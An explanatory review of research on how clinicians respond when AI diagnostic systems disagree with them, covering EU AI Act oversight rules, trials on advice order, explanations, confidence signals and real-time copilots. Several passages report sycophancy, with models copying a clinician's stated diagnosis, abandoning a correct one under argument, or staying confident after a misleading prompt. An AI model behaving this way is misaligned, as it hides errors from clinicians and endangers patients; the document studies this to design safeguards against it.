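Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to remain aware of automation bias, to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act*, and to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, from 2 December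 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU may also limit some of the requirements where they overlap with existing medical device laws.

Neither set of rules tells a clinician when to overrule a system, and having the power to overrule it doesn't protect a clinician who does so wrongly. A general chatbot may also fall outside both sets if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use, even though many doctors use it that way.

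### Whether to defer, overrule or ask another doctor

Philosophers have proposed three ways for a clinician to handle a disagreement with an AI system: defer to it, overrule it or ask another doctor. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) test each option on an invented case of a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung, a history of bleeding from the gut and chronic kidney disease. An AI system that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr. Parker, an experienced physician, prefers close monitoring without drugs, partly because the patient is afraid of bleeding. Clinical guidelines don't settle which of them is right.

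The case for deferring is that a clinician should follow the most reliable source available. Bjerring and Busch argue that a practitioner who takes the evidence seriously will follow a superior system, but they worry that this could undermine patient-centred care. Grote and Berens argue that when a dermatologist and a system disagree with similar confidence, deferring to the system seems reasonable because it probably learned from several experts. The melanoma, ear and Barrett's studies lend some support to this view, since clinicians in all three would have been right more often if they had always accepted the system's answer when it contradicted theirs.

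Pozzi and colleagues object that claims about AI's accuracy are often inflated, and that accuracy alone can't settle a treatment decision. The system may not know what the patient fears, and Dr. Parker must be able to explain the decision to the patient. They also argue that deferring to AI undervalues clinicians' "gut feeling", which can reflect years of experience that is hard to put into words. But gut feeling can also mislead. In the Barrett's study, where many endoscopists went by feel, about three-quarters of their rejections were mistaken.

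Letting clinicians overrule the system keeps a person responsible for the decision, and that person can examine the patient and catch an absurd recommendation. Article 14 and guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association support this power. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules don't specify when overruling is justified, so a clinician who dislikes algorithms can reject good advice. They cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, in which five people were seriously hurt after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that similar cases in medicine are poorly documented. Clinicians who have the final decision can still choose to defer to the system most of the time.

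Kempt and Nagel propose that a second physician review the case whenever an AI system contradicts the first physician's diagnosis. They argue that two physicians can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility, which a physician and an AI system can't do as equals.

In the earlier example of an independent system, the clinician and the system disagreed in 35% of cases, and the system was right in 57% of those. A second physician who is as accurate as the first, and whose errors are also independent, would side with the right answer in 75% of these disagreements. If the second physician's opinion settled them, overall accuracy would be about 86%, compared with 75% if the clinician always overruled the system and 80% if the clinician always deferred to it.

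That gain requires a second physician in more than a third of cases, and it shrinks if both physicians tend to make the same mistakes. Pozzi and colleagues add that treatment for a clot can't always wait for another opinion, and that the second physician might recommend a third treatment. The rule also doesn't catch false confirmations, because it applies only when the physician and the system disagree, so a sycophantic system would prevent some of the reviews that patients most need.

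Pozzi and colleagues suggest instead that the clinician find out why they and the system disagree before deciding what to do. The two may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently or prioritize different risks. In the example, the system's advice guards against the clot and Dr. Parker's against bleeding, so both are cautious. Dr. Parker could repeat a test, look for more evidence, refer the patient to a specialist or adjust the treatment, for example by prescribing a shorter course of anticoagulants, which would address the risk from the clot without adopting the system's whole plan. Pozzi and colleagues argue that disagreement can improve decisions by revealing real uncertainty, and that clinicians should also scrutinize agreement because both sides may be wrong.

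This approach suits treatments that doctors can adjust by degrees, but there is less room for compromise when the dispute is about a diagnosis. For the breathless woman who has either embolism or pneumonia, a compromise between two treatments would make little sense, but a CT scan could show which diagnosis is right.

Pozzi and colleagues' objection to overruling also applies to the alternative, which leaves the clinician to judge what each disagreement calls for. They reject a standard protocol for all disagreements because the causes vary too much. But without a protocol, a clinician whose decision turns out badly has no agreed procedure to cite in court. A hospital could require a second look at the evidence and a written reason for the final decision without dictating whether to follow the system.

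## How order, explanations and confidence signals change reliance

A hospital can change how its clinicians rely on an AI system without retraining the model. It can decide whether they see the system's answer before or after forming their own, how much the system explains, and what it shows about its confidence. Any of these choices may lead clinicians to follow both correct and incorrect advice more often.

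Suppose a design change raises clinicians' accuracy by *g* points when the advice is right and lowers it by *h* points when the advice is wrong. If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, the net change in accuracy is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*). For example, if *g* is 6 and *h* is 9, the change improves overall accuracy only if the system is right more than 60% of the time.

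### Whether the clinician or the system answers first

The trial by Everett and colleagues is the main test of whether it matters if physicians consult a chatbot before or after answering. Each of the 70 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group of 27 pasted each case into a customised GPT-4 and could read its five diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

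Physicians scored 85% on average when they saw the AI first and 82% when they saw it second. The baseline without AI was 75%, taken from the second group's answers before they saw the AI. The model alone averaged 87%. The paper's abstract gives 90%, apparently because it rounds the median of 89.5%.

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. That advantage is hard to generalize because the model usually did better than the physicians, so deferring to it was a good strategy. The paper doesn't report results separately for right and wrong advice.

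Some physicians did worse after reading the AI's analysis. Among those who answered before seeing it, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8%. Eleven of the 12 fell by one point out of four. There is no equivalent figure for the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first, because they never gave an unaided answer.

The model could also combine the two opinions in a table of possible diagnoses, which showed whether the clinician, the model or both had proposed each one and listed the evidence for and against it. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement, because an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring had found none. In that trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), half of the 50 physicians had access to an unmodified GPT-4 chatbot. Their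 median score was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, although the chatbot alone scored 92%.

The synthesis may not explain the difference between the trials. Physicians in the later trial had more experience with chatbots, and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case, so the model nearly always had the full facts. The synthesis's contribution is unknown because no group used the customised model without it.

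Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether it matters when physicians see an image classifier's prediction. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each of 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from 12 images. Some answered alone and then again with the prediction. Others answered with the prediction first and then reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen. By the end, both groups had seen the same information, and their accuracy was almost the same.

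Seeing the AI's answer first seemed to increase deference. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on images the AI got right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But each of the study's eight combinations of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, so the increase amounts to three or four people.

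The label is also a crude measure of deference. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If two images came with wrong advice, a physician who ignored the AI completely would therefore still get both wrong about 78% of the time (0.885²), and could be given the same label.

Other evidence supports showing advice early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. Early advice may have less influence in a busy clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial, conducted in real care, of a chatbot that patients used before a consultation. A classifier could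 not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show how they responded when the chatbot was wrong.

### Separate assessments

Clinicians may defer to a model's answer if they see it first, but a model that sees the clinician's answer first may copy it, as GPT-4 did in the Everett trial. Neither order therefore produced the two independent opinions that Everett and colleagues wanted.

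Software could keep the doctor's and the model's assessments apart. The doctor treating the breathless woman would record "pneumonia" in a form, and the software would send the model her symptoms and test results without that diagnosis. It would show the two answers side by side only after saving both. The doctor could not defer to the model's answer before recording their own, and the model would have no clinician's opinion to copy, provided that the software also removed earlier clinicians' suspicions from the record.

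Experiments have tested parts of this arrangement. In Xu and colleagues' study, some physicians committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and the classifier never received their diagnosis. The two assessments were therefore independent, but the final accuracy was no better than when the AI went first. The study can't show how much it would help to hide the clinician's opinion from a chatbot, because the classifier didn't receive that opinion in either order.

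No trial appears to have compared having the clinician and chatbot assess a case separately with an ordinary conversation, in which the chatbot reads the clinician's diagnosis before replying. The argument for separation therefore rests on good evidence that models copy the diagnosis they are given and weaker evidence that clinicians defer more when they see the model's answer first. A trial comparing the two would need to include cases in which the clinician starts out wrong.

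Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer also has drawbacks. They may become reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it. This may be why the dermatologists described earlier hardly moved towards the AI's ratings, though that study had no group that saw the AI first. Answering first may also take longer. In the Everett trial, physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

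Some of those six had pasted in only the case, without their own answers. This accidentally kept the model's answer independent of theirs, which its instructions had failed to do. A hospital would do better to build this separation into the software than to depend on clinicians to leave out their answers.

Even if the clinician and the model first answer independently, a sycophantic model may drop its diagnosis of embolism when the doctor argues for pneumonia. The software should therefore keep both original answers on the screen during any discussion. It could also compare the two answers itself rather than rely on the model to do so, since the customised model in the Everett trial omitted this synthesis in 10% of cases where the physician had answered first.

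### What explanations do to right and wrong advice

An explanation could help a clinician recognise bad advice or make it more convincing. Xu and colleagues compared four ways of presenting a prediction. One showed only the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence. The others added a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

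They also tested 623 members of the public, who had to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Their accuracy changed as follows after they saw the AI's prediction:

| | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. By the formula above, explanations would help this group overall if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI was right on 83% of the images, so the explanations raised average accuracy even though they made its errors more harmful.

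The physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease without a list of options. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but this was true only of the averages.

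Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about two percentage points at most, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, and Columbia DBMI calls it a "firewall". However, the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy and had little to lose, while the public started at 69.7% and could fall much further. A physician's accuracy also wouldn't change if they replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

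The two tasks were not comparable, so the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more, which suggests that expertise matters. But the experiment can't show that physicians would resist wrong advice on cases they normally get right, where such advice does the most damage.

One clear benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows when to be unsure can order another test or ask a colleague, even if the explanation hasn't improved the first diagnosis.

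Studies of dermatologists give a more favourable picture of explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations that resembled clinicians' reasoning increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and that the improvement did not depend on experience. Explanations may work better when they use features that specialists already look for, though neither result separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

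### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

The form of a written explanation may matter as much as whether there is one. Spitzer and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

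| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first answer was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave the same answer when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave the same answer when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges show separate results for cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Only the step-by-step format produced a statistically significant gain over no AI.

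Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians detect the model's errors. The table supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the single diagnosis, because radiologists rejected errors about as often in both of those formats. Most of its advantage over the single diagnosis seems to come from the model giving more correct answers and radiologists following correct answers more often.

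The formats also gave wrong answers on different cases. The list's first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, the single diagnosis in five and the step-by-step answer in four. When the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the single diagnosis and 78% without AI. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, though these percentages imply that only eight cases remained. A separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for the correctness of GPT-4's answers, still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning.

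The list's poor results matter because chatbots often answer diagnostic questions with a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diseases can look like a complete set, so physicians stop considering others. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases and first in 65%, so a physician who reads the whole list may find the right answer below a wrong one. Whether a list helps probably depends on whether physicians treat it as a set of possibilities or just adopt the first item.

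### The "transparency paradox"

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found that explanations improve decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it's wrong, which they call the AI transparency paradox. The participants were 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years, though the researchers often call them physicians. The students were paid to answer written prescribing questions, each with five possible drugs and one correct answer, and made 3,855 decisions.

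The students first divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, then saw GPT-4o's advice and could revise their division. The researchers prepared the advice beforehand, so it could not adapt to a student's opinion. The advice was right on about 73% of questions. Explanations raised the probability students assigned to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong.

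The effects were much larger when the student and the AI disagreed about which drug was best:

| Probability given to the correct drug | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Student initially wrong, AI right (true conflict) | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Student initially right, AI wrong (false conflict) | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations therefore made students more likely to accept a needed correction and, by almost the same amount, more likely to abandon a right answer. In this experiment, explanations made students follow the advice more often without helping them judge whether it was right. They still raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points because the advice was usually right.

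The paper's financial estimates have a much weaker basis. It values explanations for everyone at $1.82 billion a year, and giving them mainly to less competent users at $2.59 billion. Both estimates apply the students' results to an assumed 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and an assumed cost of $11,000 per error. The researchers did not test the selective policy. Its main practical difficulty is that the software would have to identify which doctors are less competent, or which of its own answers are likely to be wrong.

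### Probabilities and traffic lights

A confidence signal should make clinicians more sceptical of wrong advice without making them reject correct advice. The simplest signal is a probability. Khanna and colleagues showed some students one recommended drug and others two drugs, each with a probability, such as 70% and 30%.

| Probability given to the correct drug | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
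| One drug, no explanation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One drug, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, no explanation | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two drugs with probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

The researchers conclude that probabilities backfired, because adding an explanation to wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points when they saw probabilities and by 3.1 when they didn't. But students who saw both probabilities and an explanation did slightly better on wrong advice than those who saw a single unexplained recommendation. Without explanations, probabilities made students more cautious about all advice. Their accuracy rose 7.8 points when the advice was wrong and fell 3.3 when it was right, which left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

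The format with probabilities also named a second drug, which was sometimes the correct one, so some of the gain on wrong advice may have come from seeing that drug rather than from the expression of doubt. To separate these effects, a trial would have to show the same two drugs with and without probabilities.

A confidence rating is useful only if it falls when the model is more likely to be wrong, and language models' ratings of their own answers often don't. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that when the prompt included a misleading opinion from an authority, models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. If a model has adopted a clinician's mistake, its confidence rating may therefore make the mistake look safer.

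*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which the confidence signal came from other models. Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the team's earlier trial of planted errors, physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, three of which contained serious mistakes.

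The trial gave some physicians two cues alongside the recommendations. The first was general and reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was specific to each case and combined a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements by three models from different families. Physicians who received both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

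The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The case-specific rating seems more promising, because a benchmark score is the same for every case and physicians can't use it to decide which recommendation to doubt. The benchmark score might still have made physicians check more carefully in general. The published summary gives only the overall gain, so it's unclear whether the cues ever led physicians to reject good advice.

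How well a traffic light works depends on how many errors it catches. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 16 of these and for eight of the 80 right ones. Then 67% of the recommendations marked red are wrong (16 ÷ 24), compared with 5% of those marked green (4 ÷ 76). If the light catches only five of the errors and still turns red for eight right recommendations, 17% of those marked green are wrong (15 ÷ 87), which is little better than the 20% error rate overall. Clinicians who check less carefully when they see green could then do worse than they would without the light.

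The errors that the researchers planted in ChatGPT's recommendations may have been easier to catch than natural ones, because the other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT is wrong because a case is misleading, models with similar training may be wrong too. A hospital using this method would also have to hide the clinician's opinion from the rating models, which might otherwise approve a wrong answer because the clinician had suggested it.

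Even a well-designed signal may make clinicians more confident without making them re-examine the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they changed their readings after seeing an AI's assessment of a mammogram. Their reasons for changing the BI-RADS category included findings they had overlooked and greater trust in the AI, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

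### Suggestions that appear during a consultation

A system can also give unprompted advice while a clinician is still talking to the patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a system that listened to the conversation and continuously updated a list of diagnoses, questions and examinations. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They could see the copilot's display in 140 of these, while in the other 120 it ran hidden in the background.

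Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the display and 62.3% without it. They had no other diagnostic resources in either condition, which probably made the copilot look more useful than it would in normal practice. The researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the copilot's manufacturer.

Running the copilot in the background showed how often physicians would have reached its answer by themselves. The table's totals for right suggestions are based on the assumption that every consultation had a right suggestion unless it was classed as having a wrong one.

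| Physician's first diagnosis matched the copilot's suggestion | Display hidden | Display visible |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Suggestion wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Physicians matched 40% of the copilot's wrong suggestions even when the suggestions were hidden, presumably because the same features of the case misled them. Without this hidden condition, all 29 matches with visible wrong suggestions might have been attributed to automation bias. As with the students' explanations, showing the suggestions increased agreement about equally whether they were right (about 18 points) or wrong (about 16 points).

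The effect of showing physicians wrong suggestions remains uncertain. After adjustment for the physician and the case, physicians agreed with 55.8% of visible wrong suggestions and 38.8% of hidden ones, a difference of 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). However, judging from the counts, physicians' first diagnosis was right in only six of the 51 consultations with a visible wrong suggestion, compared with 14 of the 47 with a hidden one. This would be more worrying than agreement alone, because it suggests that seeing the wrong suggestion led physicians to miss some diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

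The copilot seemed to help most on hard cases. It raised top-three accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases, but accuracy fell by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter. The researchers defined difficulty by how often physicians without the display had failed, which exaggerates this contrast. If those physicians got a case right by luck, it would count as easy, and physicians with the display would tend to look worse by comparison. Still, a physician who already has the right diagnosis can gain little from a suggestion and may abandon that diagnosis for a wrong one.

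### How to word a contradiction and when to interrupt

No study described here randomly assigned clinicians to different wordings of the same contradiction, so advice on wording must rely on related evidence. Spitzer and colleagues' results give some support to presenting reasoning that leads to one diagnosis, especially when the alternative is a list whose first item the clinician may simply adopt. Khanna and colleagues' results show that persuasive reasons can be just as effective when the answer is wrong. A useful contradiction should therefore include something the clinician can check.

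For the breathless woman, the system might write: "I disagree that pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis. The sudden onset makes embolism more likely, although the fever fits pneumonia. A CT scan could distinguish them." This response states the disagreement and the alternative, gives evidence for both diagnoses, and proposes a test. "Have you considered other causes?" would be gentler, but the doctor could easily answer yes and continue with antibiotics.

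Specific facts also make the system's mistakes easier to catch. One physician in the Everett trial noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold. The physician objected and the model corrected itself. If the model had given only a diagnosis, the physician might have missed the mistake.

Xu and colleagues recommend a brief explanation for routine cases and more evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. Zewe suggests asking for the clinician's hypothesis and then using the AI to highlight other possible conditions. No trial has tested either proposal. Cusacovich and colleagues propose that their copilot display uncertainty more clearly, warn about incomplete evidence, and prompt clinicians to consider alternatives before accepting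 a suggestion, but they did not test these changes.

A system that interrupts whenever it disagrees could overwhelm clinicians with minor objections, so it needs a threshold for interrupting. *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025) describes one existing approach, a virtual urgent-care service whose AI withholds its recommendations when its confidence is low. According to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, this happened in 21% of cases. The 2025 study compared the AI's recommendations with physicians' decisions and did not test whether withholding advice improved those decisions.

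Withholding uncertain advice should reduce the number of wrong recommendations, but it can also remove a useful warning. The service defined low confidence as an intermediate probability that the patient needed referral to an emergency department. A system that estimates a 30% chance of embolism can't be confident in the diagnosis, but a doctor about to send the patient home with antibiotics needs to know about that risk. The threshold for interrupting should therefore depend on the system's confidence, how dangerous it would be to miss the disease, and whether the clinician's plan already covers it.

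If the system gives no opinion, the clinician should be able to tell why. A doctor could take the lack of an opinion from a chatbot as reassurance, as readers in the Nottingham mammography study may have done when the AI left a cancer unmarked. A blank space could mean either uncertainty or agreement, whereas a message such as "Not enough information to assess the risk of embolism" would show the doctor that the question remains open.
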